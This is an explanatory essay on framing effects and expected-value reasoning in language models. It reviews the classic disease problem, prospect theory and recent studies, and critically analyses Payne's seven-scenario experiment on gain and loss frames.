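# Scenario wording and expected-value calculation as sources of cognitive bias in language models

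## Framing effects, expected value and how bias is measured in a language model

Large language models often choose differently when the same gamble is described as a gain rather than a loss. Psychologists, who found the same pattern in people decades earlier, call this a framing effect, a change in choice caused by describing the same outcomes and probabilities in different words. One explanation is that the wording itself causes the change, so that mentioning deaths or defeat makes a model more likely to gamble whatever the numbers are. Another is that the model never works out the numbers, and would choose the same way under either description if it did. Both could be partly true, and Payne (2025) tried to separate them in *An Analysis of AI Decision under Risk*.

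### The disease problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an outbreak expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 students chose between options A and B. Another group of 155 read the same story and chose between options C and D.

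| Option | What the students read, in short | Expected survivors | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 people saved | 200 | 72% |
| B | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 1/3 × 600 + 2/3 × 0 = 200 | 28% |
| C | 400 people die | 600 − 400 = 200 | 22% |
| D | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 600 − (1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 600) = 200 | 78% |

Saving 200 of 600 people means letting 400 die, so A and C are the same option, and B and D are the same gamble. Yet most students chose the certain option when the outcomes were worded as lives saved and the gamble when they were worded as deaths. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal in groups of university faculty and physicians.

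The third column uses expected value (EV), which is the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability. For an option that yields payoff x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on,

EV = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

Someone who cares only about expected value is risk-neutral and would be indifferent between all four options. Most people are not risk-neutral, and it is not irrational to prefer 200 certain survivors to a gamble with the same average. Expected utility theory, the standard economic theory of choice, allows for that preference by giving each outcome a utility that need not rise in proportion to its size. But the theory does not allow the preference to switch when only the description changes, so a person who prefers 200 certain survivors to the gamble under one description should also prefer them under the other.

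This makes "failure to calculate" a weaker explanation than it sounds. The options in the disease problem have equal expected values, so calculating them doesn't help a person choose. Someone could do the arithmetic perfectly and still lean towards A in one version and D in the other. To remove the inconsistency, they would have to convert 400 deaths back into 200 survivors and see that both versions present the same choice.

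Among people, skill with numbers seems to matter. Peters and Levin (2008), in *Dissecting the risky-choice framing effect*, found that the frame had a large effect on less numerate people's choices, beyond what their separate ratings of each option's attractiveness explained. For highly numerate people, those ratings accounted for almost all of the choices. This fits the idea that numerate people form their preferences from the numbers, though the frame could still have influenced the ratings.

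### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, had already proposed an account of risky choice that explains the switch. People, they argued, judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually whatever they have at the moment, instead of judging the total they would end up with. A value function, v, gives the subjective worth of each gain or loss. It flattens out as gains grow, so that the step from 100 to 200 feels bigger than the step from 1,100 to 1,200, and it flattens out in the same way as losses grow. It is also steeper for losses than for gains. A further function, π, turns each probability into a decision weight, generally too high for very small probabilities and too low for larger ones. In the basic case, a gamble that yields x with probability p and y with probability q is then worth

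V = π(p)v(x) + π(q)v(y)

A made-up value function can reproduce the disease result without any arithmetic error. Suppose a gain of x is worth √x, a loss of x is worth −√x, and the probabilities are unchanged. Saving 200 people for certain is worth √200, about 14.1, while the gamble is worth 1/3 × √600, about 8.2, so the certain option is preferred. In the loss frame, 400 certain deaths are worth −√400 = −20 and the gamble is worth −2/3 × √600, about −16.3, so the gamble is preferred. Any value function that is also concave for gains and convex for losses gives the same rankings. The frame changes only the reference point, so the reader counts gains from 600 deaths when the wording is "saved" and losses from no deaths when it is "die".

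Most of the problems in the 1979 paper were gambles described with little more than amounts and probabilities, whereas the disease problem has a story. In one, 80% of respondents preferred 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, although the gamble has the higher expected value, 3,200. When Kahneman and Tversky turned the gains into losses, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000. This reversal is not strictly a framing effect, because winning 3,000 and losing 3,000 are different outcomes.

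Another pair of bare gambles does meet the definition of a framing effect. Kahneman and Tversky told one group to imagine receiving 1,000 pounds and then choosing between a certain 500 more and an even chance of 1,000 more. They told another group to imagine receiving 2,000 and then choosing between a certain loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both groups were choosing between ending up with 1,500 and an even chance of ending up with 1,000 or 2,000. In the gain version 84% took the certain option, and in the loss version 69% gambled. People therefore show the effect without a story about a war or an epidemic, and if models need such a story to show it, they differ from people in that respect.

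### Kinds of framing

Researchers use the word "framing" for several effects, and a result about one may not carry over to another. Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, distinguished risky-choice framing, in which wording changes willingness to take a risk, from attribute framing, in which it changes the evaluation of a single property, and goal framing, which concerns how persuasive a message is. Attribute framing involves no gamble. For example, an operation sounds better with "90% survival" than with "10% mortality". *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023) tested GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, for attribute framing. The model had to say how a doctor would rate a medicine from 1 to 7, given either that 70 of 100 patients improved after taking it or that 30 of 100 did not. A model that gives different ratings for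 the two descriptions is inconsistent, but it has not miscalculated an expected value, because the task doesn't involve one.

*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of leading questions by giving models a fixed set of facts and varying which answer the question presupposes. In one case, a person wants to know which office of a closed chain store to name in a small-claims action, and the model has to say whether this is a question about courts. The prompt might be a direct question, a leading one such as "This is not a courts question, correct?", or one that names a wrong category such as consumer law. The nine openly available models averaged between 52% and 61% on such yes-or-no questions, and none answered every version of any one case correctly. Because each question has a right answer, a shift with the wording produces plain errors, whereas the disease problem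 has no right answer and the fault shows up only when the two frames are compared.

Even in risky choice, paired descriptions can be less equivalent than they look. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, while the gamble paired with it states both possible outcomes. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* examined 81 pairings of more and less complete descriptions, in samples of 906 and 521 people. The information included in the descriptions explained a substantial part of the variation in choices, which prospect theory does not predict. A considerable framing effect still remained when the descriptions were balanced. A loss frame can therefore affect choices both by mentioning losses and by leaving out other information.

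### How a language model comes to an answer

A language model takes in a text and computes the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, which is called pretraining. They then shape how it responds through fine-tuning, often with example answers and people's ratings of its output. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) think it likely that models pick up human biases from this material, since it comes largely from people.

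*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compares how conversational and reasoning models respond to framing. Conversational models are tuned for dialogue and answer without long preparation, while reasoning models have had further training to work through a problem at length before answering. Either can also explain its choice in a written rationale, but the rationale may not show how the model chose. For example, a model may write that the options "have equal expected value" without having used that calculation to choose. If the model writes the rationale after its choice, the rationale cannot have produced the choice. A rationale written first can influence the choice because the model computes its answer from text that includes it, but a factor the rationale never mentions may have had more influence.

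### Scoring the effect

The same prompt can lead a model to the certain option on one run and to the gamble on the next, because there is usually an element of chance in how it picks each word. Experimenters therefore run each version many times, each time in a new conversation so that no earlier answer is in view. They count how often the model takes the safe option in each frame and subtract:

framing gap = % safe choices in the gain frame − % safe choices in the loss frame

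The gap for the 1981 students was 72 − 22 = 50 percentage points. Prospect theory predicts a positive gap, and a negative one means that the model took more risks with gains than with losses. Other scales use the same comparison. Malberg and colleagues, who tested 20 models for 30 biases, put the difference between a pair of answers on a scale from −1 to 1. When a scenario offers three options, as Payne's do, an experimenter can score them 0, 1 and 2 in order of riskiness and compare the averages.

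Some of the first tests used GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) found that it showed a framing effect on bare gambles and two of the five other biases they looked for. In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) gave the model 704 versions of the disease problem. It chose the risky option 45% of the time when the text described saving people and 74% of the time when it described people dying.

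A famous problem is hard to use as a test because, as Binz and Schulz pointed out, it may have been in the model's training data, and the model may then repeat the usual human answer without weighing the options. Experimenters avoid this, at least partly, by changing the numbers or inventing new scenarios.

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, used four scenarios, each with 600 units at stake: people in an outbreak, equipment in a storm, hectares in a wildfire, and a reserve fund of $600,000. The safe option always kept a third of the total. They wrote every scenario in both frames and ran each version 30 times, which makes 120 runs per frame for each model. GPT-4.1 took the safe option in all 120 gain-frame runs and in about 46 of the 120 loss-frame runs, or 38%. Its gap is 100 − 38 = 62 points. The other five models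 moved in the same direction:

| Model | Safe choices, gain frame | Safe choices, loss frame | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 |

(Qwen3's gap is 69 and not 70 because Chandramouli and Gernand subtracted before rounding.)

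Writing every scenario in both frames helps separate the effect of the frame from the effect of the subject matter. The original set presented the outbreak and the fund only as gains, and the storm and the wildfire only as losses. With that set, a model that was simply more cautious about people than about equipment would have seemed to show a framing effect. The 120 runs in each frame are 30 repeats of each of four texts, so they give a good idea of how consistently a model answers those four but a much poorer idea of how it would answer a fifth.

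This experiment leaves open whether expected-value calculation is a source of bias. The models had to reply with a single letter, and Chandramouli and Gernand switched off Gemini's extended working, so no model could write out a calculation. Calculation would not always have shown the two options to be equal, either. In the outbreak and storm scenarios, the gamble has a one-in-three chance of success and the same expected value as the safe option, 200 units. In the fund and wildfire scenarios, the text gives the chance only as 10% to 50%, so the gamble's expected value could be anywhere from $60,000 to $300,000 for the fund and from 60 to 300 hectares for the wildfire.

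A small gap is harder to interpret than a large one because it can arise in different ways. A model that always takes the certain option has a gap of zero, and one that computes a tie and then picks at random has a gap close to zero. In another part of the experiment, models could first read up to four short cards with more detail about the options, and GPT-4.1's gap fell to 4 points. It took the safe option 100% of the time in the gain frame and 96% in the loss frame, and most of the added details counted against the gamble, so the small gap seems to reflect caution more than calculation. To tell the two apart, an experimenter needs options whose expected values differ, so that the calculation favours one of them.

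## One gamble told as seven stories

In the narrative part of his study, Payne changed the story but kept the expected values equal. A model always chose between a certain 0.5 points, an even chance of 1.0 and a one-in-four chance of 2.0. The points stood for a lead in a game, a share of a market, control of territory or something similar. If a model takes more risk in one story than in another, the expected values can't be the reason.

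The five models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended "thinking", which Payne counts as two. He left out Gemini 2.5 Pro because it often refused to make the military decisions. He ran every scenario on each model 25 times in a gain frame and 25 times in a loss frame, for 1,750 runs in all, and each reply contained a choice and a written rationale. He wrote the scenarios himself so that they would not be in the models' training data. In a separate condition, he gave two of the models the same gamble as a formal statement with no story.

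Three of the stories are civilian. A chief executive considers a merger, a mid-career professional looks for a new job, and a coach picks tactics for the last two minutes of a championship game. In three others, the model leads "State A" in a dispute with "State B" over islands, a land border or a trade route. The seventh is the border dispute in French.

| Option | Payoff in points | Expected value | Variance | In the championship | In the border dispute | Risk score |
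|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 for certain | 0.5 | 0 | Control the tempo | Negotiate | 0 |
| Middle | 50% chance of 1.0, otherwise 0 | 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5 | 0.25 | Balanced attack | Match State B's forces | 1 |
| Riskiest | 25% chance of 2.0, otherwise 0 | 0.25 × 2.0 = 0.5 | 0.75 | All-out attack | Full military operation | 2 |

(Variance measures how widely the possible payoffs spread around the expected value. Payne gives 0.375 for the riskiest option, but 0.25 × 2² − 0.5² comes to 0.75.)

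Payne calculated a framing score by subtracting the average risk score in the gain frame from the average in the loss frame. In the English border dispute, the models took the middle option in 92 of 123 usable loss-frame replies and 38 of 117 gain-frame replies, and never took the riskiest. The averages are 0.748 and 0.325, which gives a score of about +0.42 for all the models together. Scores can run from −2 to +2, and a positive score means more risk-taking in the loss frame, as prospect theory predicts. The scale is rough because each step between options counts as 1, even though moving from the middle option to the riskiest adds twice as much variance as moving from the safe option to the middle one.

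### The scores

| Scenario | o3 | Claude | Claude, thinking | GPT-4o | Gemini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | +1.64 | +1.80 | +1.68 | +1.84 | +1.40 | +1.67 |
| Border dispute | +0.27 | +0.64 | +0.56 | +0.43 | +0.24 | +0.43 |
| Islands | +0.28 | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.23 | +0.24 | +0.32 |
| Border dispute in French | +0.13 | +0.40 | +0.45 | +0.12 | −0.16 | +0.19 |
| Merger | +0.08 | +0.08 | −0.24 | −0.20 | +0.12 | −0.03 |
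| Trade route | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.08 | −0.08 | −0.36 | −0.04 |
| Career | −0.48 | −0.56 | −0.60 | −0.37 | −0.52 | −0.51 |

Payne ran a significance test on each of the 35 combinations of model and scenario. At the 5% threshold, 14 show the effect that prospect theory predicts, 8 show the reverse and 13 show no significant effect.

The championship story produced by far the largest effect. Across the five models, 86% of choices in the loss frame were for the all-out attack, while 89% in the gain frame were for controlling the tempo. In the career story, the effect reversed for every model. Overall, they chose the safe option, applying for a guaranteed position, 87% of the time in the loss frame and only 42% in the gain frame. The merger story's average effect was near zero, but GPT-4o and Claude with thinking were reliably more cautious in the loss frame, while the other three models barely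 changed.

In his abstract, Payne writes that military scenarios produce "far larger" framing effects than civilian ones, but his scores don't support this. The largest positive average (+1.67) and the largest negative average (−0.51) both come from civilian stories. His discussion fits the data better because it groups the sporting scenario with the military ones. The military stories do stand out for consistency. In both the islands scenario and the English border dispute, all five models took more risk in the loss frame.

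The military scores are modest partly because the models hardly ever escalated, doing so once in 720 usable replies to the three English disputes between states. Payne suggests that the language of crisis and diplomacy brings out a "responsible actor" heuristic, but there are simpler explanations. A full military operation can kill people and start a wider war, and the points don't include those harms. The points also don't match the wording of the scenario. In the border dispute, negotiating recovers half the territory and earns 0.5 points, so the whole territory should be worth 1.0, but the operation to take the "entire" region earns 2.0. A model that went by the land instead of the points would value that operation at 0.25 × 1.0 = 0.25, half as much as negotiating. This mismatch is the same in both frames, so it can't produce a framing effect, but it can limit one, because a model that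 never escalates can't score above +1.

The framing effect was smaller in the French version of the border dispute than in the English one, and nearly all of the difference came from the gain frame, where the models negotiated 68% of the time in English and 40% in French. In the loss frame, they negotiated about 25% of the time in either language. Payne thinks the French terms, or the culture behind the French training data, make escalation look more acceptable. The difference could also be a quirk of the translation, because he tested only one.

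Other evidence suggests that the language of a prompt affects risk-taking. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, had GPT-4o and o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, act as survey respondents choosing between lotteries. Real people in Hong Kong and Nanjing had already chosen between the same lotteries. Both models predicted those people's choices less accurately when prompted in Chinese than in English, although Chinese was closer to the respondents' everyday language.

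### A coach who wants to win

In the championship scenario, the two frames differ in more than wording. The gain-frame team is level with two minutes left, and the loss-frame team is 15 points behind. A coach who wants to win has good reason to treat these games differently. An ice hockey coach whose team is a goal down near the end will often swap the goalkeeper for an extra attacker, which makes a heavier defeat more likely but improves the chance of drawing level.

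Suppose that in a simplified game only winning matters, any points from the chosen option go straight onto the team's score, and nothing else happens before the end. If the team starts with a margin of s and the option adds X, the coach should choose the option with the highest P(s + X > 0), the probability of finishing ahead.

| Option | Chance of winning when level (s = 0) | Chance of winning when 1.5 behind (s = −1.5) |
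|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for certain | 100% | 0% |
| 50% chance of 1.0 | 50% | 0% |
| 25% chance of 2.0 | 25% | 25% |

When the teams are level, the certain 0.5 wins the title. A team that is 1.5 behind loses with 0.5 or 1.0, so it can win only by taking the 2.0 gamble. (If a drawn game counts as half a win, the first column becomes 100%, 75% and 62.5%, and the order stays the same.) A coach who always maximises the chance of winning would therefore pick the safest option when level and the riskiest when behind. This coach would get a framing score of +2, higher than any model's, despite having a single consistent goal and no bias.

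Expected utility theory can account for this coach's preferences. The three options have the same expected points, but the coach values points only as a way to win the title, so their expected utilities differ. The safe option is best if the team is less than 0.5 points behind, the middle option is best from 0.5 up to 1 point behind, and only the riskiest option can win from 1 up to 2 points behind. At 2 or more points behind, no option can win.

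Payne's loss frame differs from the simplified game in two ways. The team is 15 points behind, and the coach's options prevent the opponent from scoring more rather than adding to the team's own score. If the opponent would otherwise score another 2 points, the team ends up between 15 and 17 points behind whatever the coach does. If the numbers are taken literally, a coach who cares only about the title has no reason to attack.

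The rest of the prompt suggests the opposite, however. It says that the coach's decision "will determine whether your team wins or loses the title", and it presents the all-out attack as a way to keep the game winnable. In a rationale that Payne prints, GPT-4o dismissed controlling the tempo as unlikely to change the outcome and chose the all-out attack in the hope of a comeback. Yet it had just correctly described that attack as a 25% chance of keeping 2 points off the opponent's score. If the rationale reflects how it chose, GPT-4o was trying to win, as a coach would, but misjudged what the attack could achieve.

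So the scores of +1.40 to +1.84 show that models respond strongly to the state of the game, but not how much of that response is a framing effect. A better test would give both coaches a tied game with two minutes left, one after recovering from 15 points down and the other after losing a 15-point lead. That would change the likely reference point without changing what the team needs to do.

### What else changes between the frames

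The career story has a similar problem. In the loss frame, the professional's industry is in decline, with "widespread layoffs". The gain frame describes emerging fields with substantial room for growth and mentions no layoffs. Both versions say the choice will affect the person's financial stability. The models chose in line with these circumstances, since someone who may soon be out of work has a good reason to take a guaranteed job, while someone without that worry is freer to spend time networking.

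The coach's reasoning applies here too, but it leads to the opposite choice. A team that is far behind needs a large gain, so it gambles, whereas a worker who fears unemployment needs only a secure position, so he takes the certain option. Both choices depend on the level the chooser has to reach. This explanation was made after the fact, though, and Payne didn't vary the danger of unemployment separately from the wording, so his results can't confirm it.

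Different circumstances don't always lead to different choices. In the merger story, the company is losing clients to aggressive competitors in the loss frame and has a chance to strengthen its position in the gain frame. The models accepted the current terms 66% of the time in the loss frame and 62% in the gain frame, and none ever chose the riskiest option.

The islands and border scenarios come closer to a true framing pair. In both frames, State B has occupied territory that State A claims. The payoffs are also positive in both, worded as "securing" points of territorial control in the loss frame and "gaining" them in the gain frame. But the territory is described as belonging to State A in the loss frame, while State B's behaviour is presented as a justification for State A to extend its control in the gain frame. Sending troops to defend one's own land is legally and morally different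 from sending them to expand it.

At least one rationale includes reasons for treating the options differently that don't appear in the points and don't depend on a dislike of losses as such. In the loss frame of a military scenario, o3 calculated that all three options had the same expected value, then chose to match State B's forces. It called this "legally defensible" as self-defence and objected that negotiating would give up half the area permanently and reward the incursion.

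Even so, these scenarios are probably Payne's best evidence that wording affects risk-taking, with English scores of +0.23 to +0.64. The change of verb can't fully explain these scores, because the trade scenario also switches from "securing" to "gaining" but averages close to zero.

Payne argues that the variation between stories rules out simple memorisation, since a model that had only learned to gamble when losing would do so in every loss frame, and these models didn't. That seems right, but his conclusion that "Language is the heuristic that does the reasoning" is harder to accept. A model that paid attention to the facts of each story would also behave differently in a boardroom and on a playing field.

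### Losses that read like gains

Another problem is that the loss frames present their payoffs differently. In the disease problem's loss frame, 400 people die under the safe option. In the loss frame of Payne's merger story, the safe option prevents 0.5 points of market share decline. The story gives the decline that the company avoids but not the decline that remains.

Prospect theory's prediction depends on whether the reader treats "preventing 0.5" as a reduced loss or as a gain. Suppose 2 points of market share are at risk. Preventing 0.5 then means losing 1.5 for certain, the middle option is an even chance of losing 1 or 2, and the riskiest option is a one-in-four chance of losing nothing and otherwise losing 2. With the square-root value function used earlier for the disease problem, the three options are worth about −1.22, −1.21 and −1.06, so the riskiest is the most attractive.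 But if the reader treats "preventing 0.5" as a gain of 0.5, the values are about 0.71, 0.50 and 0.35, and the safest is the most attractive, just as in the gain frame. To get the first set of values, a reader has to know how much is at risk, and Payne doesn't say.

Results from people suggest that this kind of wording can remove most of the effect. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, gave 1,697 American adults four scenarios each, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. He was repeating the experiment in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* with a larger and more representative sample. In each scenario people chose between a certain option and a gamble, and he varied which outcomes the descriptions mentioned. In terms of the original disease problem, the comparisons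 most relevant here are these:

| Safe option, gain frame | Safe option, loss frame | Chose the gamble, gain frame | Chose the gamble, loss frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 saved | 400 die | 23.8% | 47.5% |
| 200 saved | 200 do not die | 23.8% | 25.5% |
| 200 saved, 400 not saved | 400 die, 200 do not die | 25.0% | 34.9% |

(The gamble always came with both of its possible outcomes.)

The second row is the closest to Payne's civilian scenarios, and the difference between frames there is less than 2 percentage points. The match isn't perfect, because DeKay's gamble in the loss frame still mentions deaths, while the failed gambles in the merger story prevent "0.0 points" of decline. Still, people might well show no framing effect with the merger wording either, so the near-zero merger score doesn't necessarily mean that business language makes models prudent, as Payne interprets it.

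Other experiments on language models use pairs of prompts that are less alike than they seem. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked models to vote for option A or option B in a survival game. One prompt says that anyone who chooses A will survive, and that anyone who chooses B will die if less than 50% of people choose B. The other says that those who choose B will die if more than 50% choose A, and that everyone will survive if more than 50% choose B. In every model family, a larger share of models chose B with the second prompt. The increase was 18 percentage points for Grok and 90 for Claude.

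Wang and Zhang call the prompts logically equivalent, and they lead to the same deaths for almost every split of the vote. But only the first prompt states that A is always safe, and only the second states that everyone can survive together, so a reader of either prompt has to infer the other fact. The second prompt also doesn't state what happens if the vote is even. A large shift between these prompts could come from their tone, the information each leaves out, or both.

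### Whether "200" means "at least 200"

Some psychologists doubt that the two frames are equivalent even in the original disease problem. Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, points out that a number in ordinary language is often a minimum. For example, "you need 20 pounds for a ticket" means that you need at least 20 pounds. Similarly, a reader may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400.

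On that reading, options A and C are no longer the same. Option A saves between 200 and 600 people, and option C saves between 0 and 200, while both gambles still save 200 on average. A person who prefers A to the first gamble and the second gamble to C has then chosen the better option both times, so the two choices are consistent.

In an experiment published in 2014, Mandel gave people a similar problem about 600 people in a war-torn region and asked how they had understood the number in the safe option. About 64% said "at least", 30% said "exactly" and 6% said "at most". The framing effect appeared only among those who read the number as a minimum. When he expanded the safe option to cover what would happen to all 600 people, the share who read the number as a minimum fell to 24%, and the frame no longer affected choices.

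A story's context can also change how people read its numbers. Mandel told some people that only 200 vaccines would be available. Most then read "200 will be saved" as at most 200 (71%) and "400 will die" as at least 400 (64%). These readings are consistent, since if at most 200 of 600 people are saved, at least 400 die. An earlier experiment by other researchers had found no framing effect when the problem included the vaccine explanation.

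Payne cites Mandel's work to support his view that framing depends on context. The work partly supports that view, but it also raises the possibility that people who change their choice have understood two different problems and answered both sensibly.

Later evidence has been less favourable to Mandel's argument. In another of his 2014 experiments, he added the word "exactly" to the safe option. The share of people choosing that option then differed by 16 percentage points between frames (59% and 43%), compared with 32 points for the usual wording (58% and 26%). But with about 38 people in each group, the smaller difference could easily have been due to chance. Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson read the paper before it appeared in print and repeated the experiment with about 98 people in each group. In *Exactly* (Joe and Leif, 2013), they reported a strong framing effect even with the extra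 word. A colleague who used "exactly" in his classes had found the same. Among 250 students over two years, 63% in the gain frame chose the safe option, compared with 25% in the loss frame.

DeKay's fully described options also test whether people read the numbers as minimums, because it is hard to read "at least" into a statement that covers everyone at risk. With these options, the gap between frames fell from 23.7 percentage points to 9.9, still clearly greater than zero. Incomplete descriptions may therefore account for more than half of the usual effect, though not necessarily because people read numbers as minimums. He suggests that Mandel and others may have found no effect with complete descriptions because their samples were too small.

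This explanation is also harder to apply to money. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, doubt that anyone reads a fixed sum in a bare gamble as a minimum. In Kahneman and Tversky's problem about receiving 1,000 or 2,000 pounds, "a certain 500 more" can hardly mean 500 or possibly a lot more, yet people's choices still changed with the framing.

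The "at least" reading can't account for Payne's results. His safe option states a benefit in both frames, whether the points are gained, secured or prevented from slipping away. Reading 0.5 as "at least 0.5" makes that option better in both frames, so it gives a model no reason to gamble in only one. The argument applies better to experiments that contrast "200 saved" with "400 die". There, an experimenter could ask a model how it reads the number, as Mandel asked people, or describe the safe option in full.

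### What a speaker's wording gives away

Two descriptions can also be logically equivalent and still give a listener different information. Sher and McKenzie observe in *Framing Effects and Rationality* that speakers don't choose their words at random. A doctor who considers a treatment unusually good may be more likely to mention its survival rate than its mortality rate. A patient who knows this learns something from the doctor's choice of words as well as from the percentage.

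The argument takes only a line of probability. Let C be some fact that matters to the listener, such as the treatment being better than the usual one. If speakers are more likely to use frame A when C is true than when it is false, then C is more probable after hearing frame A than after hearing frame B. For example, suppose that half of all treatments are better than usual, and that doctors quote the survival rate for 80% of the better treatments and 40% of the others. A patient who hears a survival rate should then put the chance that the treatment is better than usual at 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or 67%. A patient who hears a mortality rate should put it at 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3), or 25%. (These numbers are made up.)

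Sher and McKenzie found that people do choose frames in this way. They had participants roll a die six times and describe the result. When black came up three times, 83% described the outcome in terms of black if the die had one black side, but 36% did so if it had five. People tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than expected. Listeners seem to be sensitive to this too. In another experiment, participants poured water from a full glass into an empty one until both were half full. They were more likely to hand over the glass that had started out full when asked for a "half-empty" cup.

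That is a good defence of attribute framing, such as rating a treatment more highly for its survival rate. Whether it works for risky choices is much less clear, and Sher and McKenzie themselves write "we do not know". In one of their experiments, people read a neutral version of the disease problem, said which programme they preferred and then described both programmes to an imaginary committee. Among those who preferred the certain option, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. So the wording of the certain option did carry information about the speaker's preference. But most people described the gamble in terms of both survival and death, whichever option they preferred, whereas the standard problem words both options as gains or both as losses. McKenzie and colleagues add that the wording would have to carry information that favours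 one option over the other, and they know of no study that has established this.

A language model might have learned such regularities from its training text, but this conjecture isn't needed to explain most of Payne's results. When the prompt gives the score, a coach can tell that the team is in trouble without inferring it from a subtle choice of words.

### Whether switching is a mistake

McKenzie and colleagues argue that even if two frames state the same facts and convey the same information, choosing differently between them need not be irrational, because a person's values may not settle which option is best. Someone can care about both saving as many people as possible and not gambling with lives, without having decided how to trade one off against the other. If the gain frame brings one concern to mind and the loss frame the other, the person may switch options without picking one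 that their values rule out.

Kahneman and Tversky thought that people who noticed their own inconsistency would want to correct it, but McKenzie and colleagues found little sign of this. They showed people both frames of a slightly modified disease problem, and about 20% switched their choice between frames. When shown the two versions side by side, those who had switched tended to think it was reasonable to answer them differently, and reading arguments for and against consistency hardly changed their minds. These figures cover only the 53% of participants who passed a comprehension question. People's opinions can't settle what is rational, but they are evidence against the claim that everyone regards the switch as an error once they see it.

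The equal expected values in Payne's design add a further complication. McKenzie and colleagues note that in such problems, a risk-neutral person may choose any of the options, in any pattern. A risk-neutral model could therefore gamble in every loss frame and play safe in every gain frame without ever picking an option with a lower expected value. Its choices would still depend on the story, but only between options with the same expected value.

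## Whether working out expected value weakens the effect

Payne also looked at whether working out the expected values made a difference. He had two language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, read the rationales from all seven stories and mark which ones calculated the expected value of the options. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.94 for the civilian stories and 0.92 for the disputes between states. But both models had also written some of the rationales, and two models can agree because they make the same mistakes.

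The table shows the coders' rates beside the average absolute value of the five models' framing scores. It uses absolute values because a model that becomes much more cautious in the loss frame is also responding to the frame.

| Scenario | Rationales with a calculation, coded by Claude | Coded by GPT-4o | Average size of framing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career | 80% | 80% | 0.51 |
| Merger | 72% | 71% | 0.14 |
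| Championship | 47% | 51% | 1.67 |
| Islands | 32% | 35% | 0.32 |
| Border dispute in French | 28% | 33% | 0.25 |
| Border dispute | 26% | 28% | 0.43 |
| Trade route | 20% | 23% | 0.14 |

The scores don't fall as the calculation rates rise, as they should if calculation weakened the effect. The merger and trade stories have the same average score, although models calculated more than three times as often in the merger story. The career story has the highest rate and the second-largest score. The correlation between rate and score is 0.12 under Claude's coding, or 0.26 without the championship story. With so few scenarios, neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

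Comparing two of the models leads to the same conclusion. According to Payne, o3 calculated the expected values correctly in about 85% of its military rationales, while GPT-4o rarely calculated in any story. Yet across the four disputes between states, their framing scores were similar in average size, at 0.19 for o3 and 0.21 for GPT-4o.

Payne reports only a "limited correlation" between calculation and framing. But he also writes that formal analysis "correlates with an aggregate dampening of the framing effect", and it isn't clear which numbers he bases this on. If the framing effects keep their plus and minus signs, the correlation is −0.28, but only because the career story's strong reversal then counts as the smallest effect. Without that story, the correlation is positive again.

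None of this directly tests whether calculating weakens the effect. The rates combine both frames and all five models, so we can't tell from them whether an individual choice was less sensitive to the frame when the model had calculated. The models also weren't told when to calculate, and whatever led them to do so may have affected their choices too. A better experiment would require a calculation in a random half of the runs and forbid it in the rest. Asking for more mathematics may not help, since models in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* were typically closer to a rational benchmark with brief explanations than with mathematical ones. Telling a model to attend to the underlying probabilities is another possible intervention.

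### What a tie leaves open

Payne prints two rationales in which o3 calculated that every option was worth 0.5 points and then looked for another reason to choose. In the loss-frame rationale described earlier, it matched State B's forces. In the other, it chose negotiation, which it called a "guaranteed territorial gain", so that rationale probably comes from a gain frame.

o3 gave quite different reasons for the two choices. When it chose to match, it wrote that sending forces would deter State B at a manageable risk, while negotiating would invite further incursions. When it chose to negotiate, it wrote that a settlement would build diplomatic capital. It still listed deterrence as a benefit, but wrote that State A could achieve it with a smaller commitment, through "visible readiness" outside the contested waters. It also now treated the 50% chance of failure, which was the same in both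 cases, as a strong reason against sending forces.

The main objection to Payne's comparison is that the options have equal expected values, as in the disease problem, so the choice has to depend on something other than the calculation. We would therefore expect his result even from a model that always chose the option with the higher expected value when there was one. Payne acknowledges that the calculation doesn't help with the decision, although a model can't know that until it has done the calculation.

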